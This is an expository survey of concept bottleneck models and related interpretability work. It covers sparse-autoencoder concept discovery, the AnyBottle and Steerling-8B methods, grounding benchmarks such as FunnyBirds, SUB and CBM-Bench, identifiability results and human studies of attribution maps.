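The vectors d are the dictionary entries and the numbers a are their activations. The dictionary usually has many more entries than z has numbers, but training keeps nearly all activations at zero for any one image. Training balances rebuilding z accurately against using few entries, and an entry that helps with both tends to represent something that recurs across images. A sparse autoencoder can describe an image as both a boat and a sunset, unlike a codebook that replaces a vector with one entry.

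DN-CBM (2024), where "DN" stands for "discover-then-name", trains a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct CLIP's image vectors. Each dictionary entry is named after the word whose CLIP text vector points in the most similar direction. A linear layer then computes the class scores from the entries' activations. In a comparison by Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) in *CFM*, DN-CBM reached 79.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, 0.7 percentage points below a linear layer on CLIP's own features.

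Because the concepts are named last, a wrong name changes the explanation but not the prediction. Users also can't choose the concepts in advance, so a doctor who wants the model to report bone spurs can't be sure that any entry will represent them. Debole and colleagues left DN-CBM out of their tests for this reason.

*Concepts from Representations* uses the concept names to make its predictions. It too starts with a sparse autoencoder on CLIP. A model that handles images and text then describes the pictures that activate each dictionary entry most and proposes names. A language model rejects names that describe backgrounds or things that can't be seen. The method then replaces the dictionary entries with the text vectors of the remaining names. It approximates each image's vector as a weighted sum of a few text vectors, discards the remainder and classifies the sum. Its accuracy averaged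 87.0 per cent over 11 datasets, compared with 87.4 for a linear layer on all of CLIP's features. A wrong name would change the prediction in this method, but it might still be useful for the same reason that random phrases are.

### Concept maps from patches

DN-CBM and Label-free CBM compute one activation per concept for the whole image, so neither shows where a concept is. SALF-CBM (2025) extends the label-free approach and, according to *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026), also predicts where in the image each concept is active.

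Wittenmayer and colleagues' model, CFM, does the same for discovered concepts. It applies a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 dictionary entries to each image patch, and about 12 entries are active per patch. An entry's activations across the patches form its concept map. CLIP's patch vectors are noisy, so CFM first averages each one with the vectors of patches that look related according to DINO, a vision model trained without labels. A patch of sail then has much the same vector as the rest of the sail.

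The training loss also arranges the concepts from coarse to fine. It penalizes errors in rebuilding the vector from the first entries in the dictionary alone, from longer lists that include them, and from the full dictionary. The early entries therefore have to capture what matters most, such as that the patch shows a boat, and later ones can add details.

CFM uses image patches to find which concepts belong together. For two concepts u and v, it takes all patches where v is active and computes the share where u is also active, weighting each patch by the strength of v. If "sailboat" is active on three patches with strengths of 5, 3 and 2, and "boat" is also active on the first two, the share is 8/10. When the share passes a threshold, u becomes a parent of v. This works only because the concepts are local. Cows and fields often appear in the same photograph, but on different patches.

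CFM also uses the hierarchy to name entries. A late entry may represent only what distinguishes a sailing boat from other boats, and no word means that. CFM therefore adds the parents' vectors to the entry's own vector before it looks for the closest word. For example, suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "boat", (0, 1) for the late entry and (0.7, 0.7) for the word "sailboat". Adding "boat" to the late entry gives (1, 1), which raises the similarity to "sailboat" from 0.71 to 1.

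CFM reached 78.9 per cent on ImageNet and 55.4 on Places365, against 80.2 and 55.1 for a linear layer on CLIP's features, so using concept maps loses little accuracy. CFM can also be used for other tasks, such as supplying the image to a caption-writing model. In that test, switching off "cake" removed the cake from the caption and left the drink in. Because the caption changed as expected from the concept's name, this is better evidence for those two concepts than any accuracy figure.

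Wittenmayer and colleagues asked people to rate about 1,000 concepts, with five raters per concept, from the images and regions where each concept was most active. More than half of the concepts were rated mostly or completely consistent. The concepts' names matched the words people chose clearly better than random names did, but this is a weak test. For parent and child concepts, a language model's output matched the direction of the relation in about 80 per cent of the pairs it evaluated, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

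Enlarging the dictionary from about 4,000 entries to 16,000 raised accuracy on ImageNet from 78.2 to 78.6 per cent, but the score for how consistently a concept picks out the same kind of region fell from 0.488 to 0.418.

### Fewer concepts for each image

Thousands of concepts are too many to check, and sparse class weights don't reduce the total much. In Label-free CBM, each ImageNet class uses about 30 concepts, but different classes use different ones. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) counted the concepts that contribute to classifying a single image and found 4,238 out of 4,521.

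Their own model, UCBM, adds a gate that depends on the image. It discovers its concepts by factorising the backbone's activations into parts that only add up and never cancel, and measures how similar an image is to each concept. Every concept has a learned threshold o, and the final layer receives

max(0, similarity − o)

With a threshold of 0.7, a similarity of 0.9 becomes 0.2 and a similarity of 0.6 becomes 0. A penalty during training raises the thresholds. Training also switches concepts off at random, because the sparse final layer otherwise depended too much on individual ones.

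| Dataset | Concepts available | Used per image | UCBM accuracy | Label-free CBM | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3,000 | 21 | 79.0% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| CUB | 200 | 81 | 74.6% | 74.4% | 76.7% |
| Places365 | 1,825 | 51 | 50.9% | 50.7% | 53.7% |

Removing the gate and the random switching raised ImageNet accuracy by only 0.6 points, so using 21 concepts instead of 3,000 lowers accuracy very little there. The reduction in concepts is smaller for birds, where an average image still needs 81 of 200. The gate shortens each explanation, but somebody still has to name the full list of concepts.

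### AnyBottle

*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) cuts the list itself. The method starts with a frozen backbone, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and an ordinary classifier, the teacher, trained on the same backbone. It then builds a concept set one concept at a time:

1. Fit the concepts chosen so far to the teacher's outputs, and find the images where the fit is worst.
2. In those images, find the patches that matter to the teacher and not yet to the concept model.
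3. Among the dictionary entries active on those patches, add the one that best accounts for the remaining error.

In one run on ten easy ImageNet classes, the eleventh round added the concept of a toothed chain, which helped with chainsaws, and the fifteenth added small spheres, which helped with golf balls. The process stops when the concept model matches the teacher or no longer improves.

A final round of training cuts the list off at random points, so the model learns to classify from the first few concepts alone. It can then stop early on easy images. The model needed only two concepts to reach 90 per cent confidence that an image showed a gorilla, but 14 to reach 95 per cent for a polar bear.

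The table shows how many concepts the method chose and how far the accuracy was above or below the teacher's, in percentage points. The last two columns are for a version whose activations can only be 0 or 1.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Gap | Concepts, 0 or 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy ImageNet classes | 10 | 34 | +0.3 | 90 | +0.1 |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 | 89 | +0.3 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 | 141 | −0.9 |
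| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 | 79 | −1.2 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 | 335 | +0.7 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 | 465 | −4.6 |

Most of these lists are short enough for a person to go through in an afternoon. The exception is the list for skin lesions, which has 447 concepts for seven classes, and this is also the task where an explanation would matter most. Stammer and colleagues attribute the long list to a difficult, unbalanced dataset, a weak teacher and a dictionary that suits ordinary photographs better than close-ups of skin. Hard concepts always needed a longer list than continuous ones, sometimes more than twice as long, which may be partly because of leakage in the continuous version.

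One of the paper's controls raises the random-word objection again. When Stammer and colleagues added dictionary entries at random instead of by the three steps, accuracy stayed within 1.4 points of the teacher's on every dataset except skin lesions, where it fell by 11.7. The random lists were mostly longer, with 129 to 265 concepts on those five datasets, and the concepts were less consistent. The three steps therefore mainly make the concept list easier to read, a benefit that accuracy hardly reflects.

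A short list of concepts also makes it practical to name each one more carefully. AnyBottle uses an automated agent that runs experiments on a concept, for example by editing an image to see whether colour or shape matters, instead of taking the closest word. The agent still makes mistakes, such as naming one concept "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet" when several of its images more likely show a chainsaw handle. Because the method copies the teacher, it also copies any shortcut the teacher takes. Stammer and colleagues hope that people will spot shortcuts more easily among a few dozen concepts, but they didn't test this with people.

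### Concepts inside language models

AnyBottle also works on text, with a language model as its backbone. Using 94 concepts, it sorted news articles by topic with 90.4 per cent accuracy, the same as a linear layer on all 31,477 active dictionary entries. On sentences from medical abstracts, it reached 76.0 per cent with 100 concepts, compared with 73.6 per cent for a linear layer on 25,893 entries.

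One language model wrote a description of each concept from the texts where the concept was most active. To test the descriptions, a second model used them to predict the concepts' activations on new texts. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.47 for news and 0.53 for medicine. The descriptions are therefore informative, but a reader who relied on them would often be wrong about when a concept is active.

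Steerling-8B (2026) puts the concepts inside a model that writes text. It splits each internal state into three parts: about 33,000 concepts learned from labels, about 100,000 that the model discovered during training, and a remainder for everything else. The path from these parts to the output is linear, so the score of each possible next piece of text is a sum:

score = labelled concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

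The contributions add up as they do in a bird classifier with three concepts, so the share that comes from concepts can be calculated in the same way. If the concepts add 8 points to a word's score and the remainder adds 2, then 80 per cent of the score comes from concepts. A high share rules out the possibility that the model relies almost entirely on the remainder and that its concepts have little effect on the output.

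A high share doesn't show that the concepts match their names. The result on random concept layers applies here because 133,000 concepts are far more than the few thousand numbers in the internal state of a typical model of this size. Even random directions could carry the whole state, and the share would then be 100 per cent. Training the labelled concepts to match their labels makes them look right on the texts used to check them. But a unit called "legal language" could match its label well and still affect the output mostly through leaked information, such as sentence length.

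Intervening on a concept is a more direct test of its name. If strengthening "legal language" makes the text read more like legal writing and changes little else, the concept has the effect its name suggests. *Codebook Features* could run a strict version of this test because the states of its invented machine were known. English has no known list of states, and each of the 100,000 discovered concepts needs a name before anyone can say what changing it should do.

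## Tests of whether learned concepts are grounded, distinct and repeatable

People have marked the wings, legs and other parts in thousands of bird photographs, so researchers can test whether a unit called "black wings" responds to wings. They can also cover a part, repaint it or draw a bird without it, and see whether the concept activations change as they should.

### Evidence from the wrong part of the bird

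In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) drew attribution maps for single concept units in models like Koh and colleagues'. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the legs with all three gradient-based methods used. Independently trained models did no better than jointly trained ones. The evidence is a few example pictures, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that the attribution methods might be unsuited to the task. Their wing maps came from integrated gradients, which can preserve an object's outline even in a partly random network, so those maps may exaggerate the problem. This effect does not as easily explain why the leg colour maps missed the legs.

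They also trained knee models with only one concept each. A predictor given the concept's true value had an error (RMSE) between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with a single concept unit had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, so the unit must have carried information about the grade beyond its concept.

The benchmark in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) scores each concept by comparing its map with the marked position of its body part, instead of relying on example pictures. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) reports that most concepts of standard models failed this test on all eight backbones.

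Covering part of an image tests whether a concept is grounded without using attribution methods. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out the area around the part a concept refers to and, separately, the area around an unrelated part. The table gives the average change in the concept's predicted probability. COCO is a collection of images of everyday scenes, and its concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. The probabilistic model represents each concept by a random vector.

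| Model | CUB, own part covered | CUB, other part covered | COCO, own object covered | COCO, other object covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 | | |
| Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

In tests on bird images, covering the part a concept describes affects the models' predictions about as much as covering another part, which indicates that the models do not rely on the right part. With the tail blacked out, a model still predicted the tail's colour, which it must have inferred from the rest of the bird. Koh and colleagues' cleaned labels reward such inferences because the labels describe the species rather than the individual photograph.

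A model can pass the covering test and still use the wrong pixels. Raman and colleagues drew simple pictures in which triangles and squares appear independently, so no shape is a clue to any other. A seven-layer network did well when they covered shapes, with an average change of 0.50 for the right shape and 0.05 for the others. But they could push a shape's activation from one extreme to the other by searching for the most disruptive change to the pixels outside its region. In every network they tried, including three-layer ones, the activation moved by at least 0.4 on average. Ordinary photographs don't contain such carefully chosen changes, so the bird results are more worrying for someone reading an explanation.

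Saralajew and colleagues built a network in which each concept score comes from one small patch, so a reader knows which pixels produced it. This restriction removed much of the extra information from the scores. A separate classifier could recover the species from them with 43 per cent accuracy, compared with 72 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50 backbone. But the concepts still weren't well grounded. When trained on the cleaned labels, the network used the head to predict concepts for the body, wings and tail.

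The same audit found that the cleaned labels agree with what annotators recorded for each photograph on only about 82 per cent of image–concept pairs. A detector that matched the annotators perfectly would therefore be marked wrong on almost a fifth of the pairs. To reach a concept accuracy of 95 per cent on CUB, which usually counts as a success, a model must report attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph.

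### FunnyBirds: removing a part and measuring the effect

Photographs can't show the same bird with and without its beak, so *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) renders artificial birds from separate parts: 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings. Of the 2,592 possible combinations, 50 serve as species. Removing the beak and running the network again shows how much the class score depended on it. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the network has been trained on this kind of image.

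The benchmark converts every explanation into one importance value per part. For an attribution map, this is the sum of the map's values within the part. Three scores between 0 and 1 then measure the explanation's quality:

- Completeness is high if the parts marked as important are enough to keep the prediction, removing them changes it, and the explanation leaves out irrelevant parts.
- Correctness compares the explanation's ranking of the parts with the ranking of the actual drops in the class score. It equals ½ + ρ/2, where ρ is the average rank correlation, so an explanation unrelated to the network's behaviour scores 0.5.
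- Contrastivity is high if the explanations for two different classes highlight the parts that belong to each.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation. BagNet had the best average of the networks. It classifies small patches separately and combines their scores, and its explanation is a map of those scores.

| Network | Explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
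|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | Its own map | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ProtoPNet | Boxes, as first published | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| ProtoPNet | Boxes, corrected | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| ProtoPNet | Similarity maps, corrected | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

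ProtoPNet, which compares patches with examples, at first came out as one of the worst. Its correctness of 0.24 corresponds to a rank correlation of about −0.5, which would mean that the parts it marked as important tended to be the ones that mattered least. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, traced this result to an error in the benchmark's code. Without the error, correctness is 0.75. They also objected to the use of rectangular boxes around the matching patches, since ProtoPNet computes a finer similarity map from which the boxes derive. With those maps, correctness rises to 0.83, higher than any of the original 24 results. (The means in the last two rows apply the benchmark's formula to the corrected scores.)

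ProtoPNet did worse in a separate check of 1,000 matched patches. Only 51 per cent touched the same body part as the prototype they were matched to, and 26.3 per cent touched no bird part. An explanation can therefore rank the parts of a bird correctly even when its matches between patches and prototypes make little sense to people.

The correctness score also assumes, for every method, that each part contributes separately, but a network's output could depend on the beak only when the tail is missing. The benchmark is still in use, and the *ProtoQuant* experiments compare prototype networks on it.

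The results don't support simply ranking built-in explanations above attribution maps. BagNet's explanation is itself an attribution map, which the network computes as a step in making its prediction. Grad-CAM, which people apply afterwards, did almost as well as BagNet's map on one backbone but much worse on another.

### SUB: a blue jay with a yellow crown

FunnyBirds requires networks trained on artificial birds. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) provides realistic test images for models already trained on CUB. Each image shows a known species with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

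Image generators asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown tend to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two images in parallel from the same random noise, one of the altered blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, they averaged the two noise predictions wherever these were similar, relaxing this constraint towards the end. An automatic check kept the best 50 of every 500 images, and people then removed unreliable combinations. The final set has 38,400 images covering 33 species and 768 combinations of species and attribute.

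A model should detect the new attribute and no longer detect the old one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to each question. The last column gives the models' concept accuracy on ordinary CUB test images and, for people, how often a photograph's annotation matches the cleaned label.

| Model | New attribute detected | Old attribute rejected | Sum | Concept accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
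| Independent bottleneck | 40.8 | 51.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 |
| Joint bottleneck | 34.3 | 54.0 | 88.3 | 96.9 |
| Separate network per concept | 0.4 | 100.0 | 100.4 | 79.4 |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7 | 87.2 | 132.9 | 81.3 |
| People | 94.0 | 96.8 | 190.8 | 82.5 |

Neither percentage means much alone, since the model with separate networks marks the old attribute as absent every time because it marks almost everything as absent. A model that marked attributes as present at random with probability p would score p on the new attribute and 1 − p on the old one, which add up to 100 per cent. The two standard bottleneck models have totals below 100 per cent. The independent one marked the old attribute as present in 48.4 per cent of cases and the new one in only 40.8 per cent, so its output matched the species' usual attribute more often than the one in the picture.

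When trained on the annotations of individual photographs, the independent model still detected the new attribute in only 32.8 per cent of cases and rejected the old one in 73.6 per cent. Differences between generated images and photographs could explain some errors. But a separate classifier recognised each of the 33 species in every test picture generated for it, so the images do preserve what identifies a species.

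Models such as CLIP, which supply the concepts for many newer bottlenecks, did better but were still unreliable. They had to choose one attribute from a group, such as all crown colours, so chance was 9.3 per cent. The best model chose the new attribute 46.8 per cent of the time, compared with 92.4 per cent for people. All the models also chose the old attribute more often than chance.

### CBM-Bench: where the concept maps fall

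Alshami and colleagues combined several of these tests in CBM-Bench. For models with annotated concepts, they trained six designs three times each on a ResNet-50 backbone. The three hard designs are Havasi and colleagues' autoregressive model and two stochastic models, one that estimates how concepts vary together for each image and one that uses a single estimate for all images. The three soft designs are the standard joint bottleneck, the concept embedding model and Almudévar and colleagues' minimal model, which penalises extra information in each unit.

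On SUB, all six models detected the new attribute in only 28 to 34 per cent of cases and rejected the old one in 50 to 61 per cent, so the two figures add up to less than 100 for every model. The concept embedding model lost the advantage it had in the original SUB tests, although its concept accuracy on CUB had risen from 81 to 96 per cent. Learning each species' standard attributes more accurately may have made it worse at recognising the attributes of an unusual bird.

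The benchmark also measures grounding from concept maps. Let A⁺(m) be the positive part of a concept's map at pixel m, and let M(m) be 1 inside the region that people marked and 0 outside it. The score is

grounding = Σ_m M(m) A⁺(m) / Σ_m A⁺(m)

If a map's positive values add up to 10 and those inside the region add up to 4, the score is 0.4. These six models don't compute maps of their own, so the researchers had to produce them with attribution methods. Input × gradient, the simplest, multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. The table shows the scores on CUB.

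| Model | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.280 | 0.652 | 0.219 |
| Concept embedding | 0.403 | 0.676 | 0.288 |
| Minimal | 0.260 | 0.525 | 0.293 |
| Autoregressive | 0.376 | 0.646 | 0.271 |
| Stochastic, per image | 0.371 | 0.684 | 0.293 |
| Stochastic, shared | 0.344 | 0.663 | 0.258 |

The choice of attribution method affects the scores more than the choice of model. Every model scores higher with Guided Grad-CAM than any model does with Grad-CAM. The minimal model also moves from last place with Grad-CAM to a tie for first with input × gradient. The rank correlation between those two methods on CUB is −0.03, so there is essentially no relation between their rankings of how well grounded the models are.

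The high scores for Guided Grad-CAM are especially suspect because it is one of the methods that failed the randomisation test. Its maps follow edges, and a bird against a blurred background has many edges within the target region. The region sizes listed for CUB are also those of whole birds, so these scores probably measure whether a map falls on the bird, not whether the map for "black wings" falls on the wings.

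The other two datasets, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, have a marked region for each part. With Grad-CAM, the models scored 0.11 to 0.17 on PartImageNet and 0.06 to 0.07 on Pascal-Part. A map spread evenly over the picture would score the part's share of the area, which averages about 0.07 on PartImageNet and 0.05 on Pascal-Part, so the models' maps are barely better than an even one on Pascal-Part.

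Some of this comes from Grad-CAM's 7 by 7 grid. Each cell covers about 2 per cent of the picture, and about half of the parts in Pascal-Part are smaller than that. A left eye covers 0.35 per cent on average, so even a map confined to the correct cell would score only about 0.17.

When a map is added afterwards, a low score can therefore result from either the concept or the attribution method. A map that the model computes itself removes some of this ambiguity. BotCL sums each concept's map to get its activation, so the map shows exactly which positions in the backbone's grid produced that activation. But the vector at each position also depends on pixels far outside its patch. Only a design such as BagNet, where each vector depends on one small patch, ties the map exactly to pixels. Even then, an exact map can reveal a badly grounded concept, as the example of the head that stood in for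 wings and tail shows.

### Purity, leakage and the cost of hard concepts

Purity measures whether each annotated concept has one predicted concept that matches it much better than any other. Alshami and colleagues start from the variation of information between an annotated concept c and a predicted concept ĉ:

VI = H(c | ĉ) + H(ĉ | c)

Variation of information (VI) is the uncertainty that remains about each of two variables when the other is known, so it is 0 for a perfect match. The agreement score is 1/(1 + VI), and purity is the gap between the best and second-best agreement scores, averaged over the annotated concepts.

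Suppose a concept is present in half of all images and its own unit detects it perfectly, so their agreement is 1. If every other unit is unrelated and also active half the time, VI is 2 bits, the second-best agreement is ⅓ and the purity is 0.67. If each concept is present in only 5 per cent of images, the same perfect detectors get a purity of just 0.36, because two rare concepts are both absent from most images. Scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare. Purity also doesn't measure whether a unit detects the concept it is named after. If the units for "black wings" and "red breast" swapped roles, each concept would still have one clear match.

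Hard models were purer than soft ones on all three datasets and had leakage scores close to zero. The table shows how much accuracy they lost in exchange, in per cent.

| Model | Type | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | hard | 72 | 9 | 58 |
| Stochastic, per image | hard | 73 | 10 | 70 |
| Stochastic, shared | hard | 73 | 10 | 52 |
| Standard bottleneck | soft | 70 | 71 | 80 |
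| Concept embedding | soft | 73 | 75 | 81 |
| Minimal | soft | 74 | 72 | 83 |
| Plain network | none | 73 | 77 | 89 |

PartImageNet has 40 concepts for 158 classes, and most are as general as "quadruped head" or "car body". A quadruped head doesn't help to distinguish one four-legged species from another. A classifier given the true concepts reached only about 12 per cent accuracy, so the hard models' 9 to 10 per cent is close to the most the concepts can support. The soft models' 71 to 75 per cent can't come from the concepts' meaning. All six models detected the concepts with 98 or 99 per cent accuracy, so a user couldn't detect this problem from concept accuracy alone.

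On CUB the hard models lose almost no accuracy, but this is weaker evidence for hard concepts than it seems. The cleaned labels give each species its own list of concepts, so a model can encode the species in yes-or-no answers without leakage in the technical sense. Saralajew and colleagues instead trained classifiers on the annotations of individual photographs, and the best reached 37.5 per cent. Those annotations contain mistakes, so this isn't a strict ceiling, but it is far below 73 per cent.

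Alshami and colleagues also switched concepts off one by one, starting with those that mattered most to the class. On CUB, the concept embedding model's accuracy averaged about 47 per cent over the whole process, while the other models averaged 7 to 11 per cent. The concept embedding model's predictions draw on many concepts, so a list of the top few would leave out much of the evidence.

They then add up the leakage score and the shortfalls in grounding and purity to get an "intervention risk", which is lower for hard models. They didn't test this sum against real interventions, and one of its three terms depends on the choice of attribution method.

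### Do discovered concepts have one meaning?

Models that discover their own concepts have no annotations to compare with. Coherence instead measures whether a concept's maps pick out similar things in different images. DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, supplies a feature vector F(m) for every pixel. For each image, the benchmark averages these vectors, weighting each pixel by its share p(m) of the concept's map, and scales the result to length 1:

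u = Σ_m p(m) F(m) / ‖Σ_m p(m) F(m)‖

Coherence is the average of u · u′ over all pairs of images in which the concept is present. A value of 1 would mean that the concept always highlights the same kind of thing.

A concept can have a moderate average similarity because its images all differ slightly, or because it has two clear meanings, such as wheels and eyes. To tell these cases apart, Alshami and colleagues take the 15 images that activate a concept most and group their vectors into two to six clusters. If the clusters in the best grouping are distinct enough, the concept counts as polysemantic, meaning it stands for several things.

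The table gives both results for 5,000 COCO photographs. Like CFM, MSAE uses a sparse autoencoder with a nested dictionary. D-CBM finds its concepts by clustering image segments.

| Model | Coherence | Polysemantic concepts | Source of the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSAE | 0.349 | 39.5% | added |
| CFM | 0.267 | 33.1% | model's own |
| D-CBM | 0.194 | 38.1% | added |
| DN-CBM | 0.185 | 61.7% | added |
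| SALF-CBM | 0.160 | 65.2% | model's own |

Coherence is low for all five, and SALF-CBM ranks last even though it has its own maps. Coherence is measured on every image where a concept is active, while polysemanticity is measured on only the 15 images where it is strongest. People usually name a concept from its strongest images too, so they may never notice how varied the rest are.

The percentages in the table depend on how distinct the clusters must be. Under a strict threshold, hardly any concept counts as polysemantic in any model. An older measure used a language model to describe the highlighted regions and counted how varied the descriptions were. By that measure, all the models were highly polysemantic, and CFM and MSAE were among the worst. In a study with 45 people and 60 concepts, the new measure correlated with human judgments at 0.51 and the older one at 0.18. The reported p-values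 are 0.023 for the stronger correlation and 0.002 for the weaker, which can't both be right for the same set of concepts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Members of the benchmark's team also helped to design CFM, DN-CBM and D-CBM, which is another reason for an independent test.

A final score measures how much the dictionary entries of the three models with sparse autoencoders differ in direction. Each entry's score is 1 minus its average positive similarity to all other entries. All three models score close to 1, but they would even with many duplicates. In CFM's dictionary of 8,192 entries, one exact copy of an entry would lower that entry's score by only about 0.0001.

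### Would another training run give the same concepts?

Suppose that in a dataset every bird with a yellow head also has black wings, and no other bird has either. Three models give the two concepts different weights for the same species:

| Weights (head, wings) | Score with both present | Score with neither | Score after switching off the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
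| (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

These models make the same predictions on every photograph in the dataset, yet they give different explanations and respond differently to a correction. A training penalty may favour one of them for reasons unrelated to birds. Penalising the squares of the weights favours (1, 1), because its squares add up to 2, while those of the other two models add up to 4. Most sparse models instead penalise the sum of the absolute values, which is 2 in all three cases, so it favours none of them.

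Learned concepts leave even more room, because the final layer can undo a mixing of the activations, as it does with random phrases. For any invertible table M,

Wt = (WM⁻¹)(Mt)

so a model with the mixed concepts Mt and the adjusted weights WM⁻¹ gives exactly the same scores. Penalties for sparse, distinct or yes-or-no concepts rule out many such mixtures, but a good class score rules out none.

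Annotation fixes what each unit should report, though not how the network should work it out. Raman and colleagues proved that a concept can be predictable from the others without any evidence of its own. Suppose there are s clues among the other concepts, each present in at least a share β of images and each wrong about the missing concept at most a share α of the time. A predictor that uses only these clues then has an error of at most

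α + (1 − β)^s

With ten independent clues, each present in 30 per cent of images and wrong 2 per cent of the time, the error bound is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 5 per cent. A "black wings" unit could therefore be about 95 per cent accurate without using any pixels of a wing. More varied training data helps. In one set of experiments, activations for images with the same true concept became more consistent as the training data included more combinations of concepts.

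A Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform nearly equally well. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it for concept bottlenecks as all models whose combined class and concept error is within a small tolerance ε of a reference model's. The method searches for members that differ from one another by training several models that share one frozen vision transformer, each with its own small set of trainable weights. Training minimises the worst class loss and the worst concept loss among the models, and rewards them for producing different concept activations for the same image.

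On five datasets, including CUB and skin lesions, they found accurate models that rely on different concepts. One model might identify a bird species by its wing pattern and another by the shape of its beak. They suggest that an expert can choose the model whose reasons make the most sense, and that disagreement between models can flag images a person should check. The result is less reassuring for someone who has only one model, because its class weights describe only one of several ways to solve the task.

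Ordinary retraining may not change the explanation much. Feng and colleagues had to reward differences to get them, and they argue that changing only the random start usually leaves the underlying concepts similar. In Espinosa Zarlenga's comparison of two strict bottleneck models, the most heavily weighted concepts also largely matched. Both results concern models whose concepts have fixed names. There is less evidence about discovered concepts. Retests of BotCL gave very different accuracies and numbers of unused concepts, and CBM-Bench has no score that compares discovered concepts across training runs.

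### When the data determine the concepts

Identifiability theorems state conditions under which every model that fits the data perfectly learns the same concepts, apart from harmless differences such as their order. *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (Rajendran et al., 2024) assumes that hidden continuous variables generate each image and that no two settings of them produce the same image. A concept is one or a few directions in the space of these variables. The learner needs several datasets, each filtered towards particular values of some concepts, such as one made up mostly of yellow-headed birds. If the datasets are varied enough, the theorem guarantees that the learner can recover each concept's value, up to its scale and zero point, without having to recover all the other hidden variables.

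*Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong et al., 2024) treats concepts as hidden variables that each take a finite number of values. The variables are arranged from general to specific. For example, a dog's breed influences the shape of its eyes. Continuous variables add the remaining detail to the image. If the variables meet certain conditions on how they generate the image and depend on one another, unlabelled images determine the discrete variables, up to a renaming of their values, and the structure that connects them.

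Both guarantees assume unlimited data and a perfectly fitted model of a particular kind. Neither covers BotCL or a sparse autoencoder trained on a few thousand photographs, and neither provides names for the concepts. They do explain why the example with yellow heads and black wings has no solution, since the two concepts always vary together in those data. CUB's cleaned labels come close to this problem because they contain at most 200 different combinations of 112 concepts.

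## Studies of people using concept explanations and attribution maps

A well-grounded, repeatable explanation may still not help the person reading it. BotCL's crowd study asked people whether they could name its concepts, but not whether the concepts helped them do a task. Other researchers gave people an explanation and a task, such as predicting a network's output or classifying an email, and measured how well they did it. The results depend a great deal on the task.

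### Predicting what a network will do

Someone who understands a network should be able to predict its output for a new image. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested attribution maps this way. In each of three rounds, people recruited online saw five images, each with the network's prediction and a map, and then guessed the network's answers for seven new images without maps. Leaving out the maps matters because a map could give away the answer without teaching anyone how the network works.

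One comparison group saw the predictions alone. Another saw maps computed only from the image, which mark eye-catching areas and contain no information about the network. If these maps had helped too, the benefit might have come merely from looking harder. Of the 1,150 people who took part, the analysis covers 723, about 30 per group in each of three tasks. The score is

utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

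In the first task, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. Half of the predictions shown were wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help. People who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted the network's answer 82.5 per cent of the time on average, and people who had seen no maps did so 61.6 per cent of the time, which gives a utility of 1.34. The second task used leaves from two plant families that have similar shapes. Maps helped less, and the plain gradient, which had barely helped with huskies, tied for first place. Only SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, helped significantly in both tasks.

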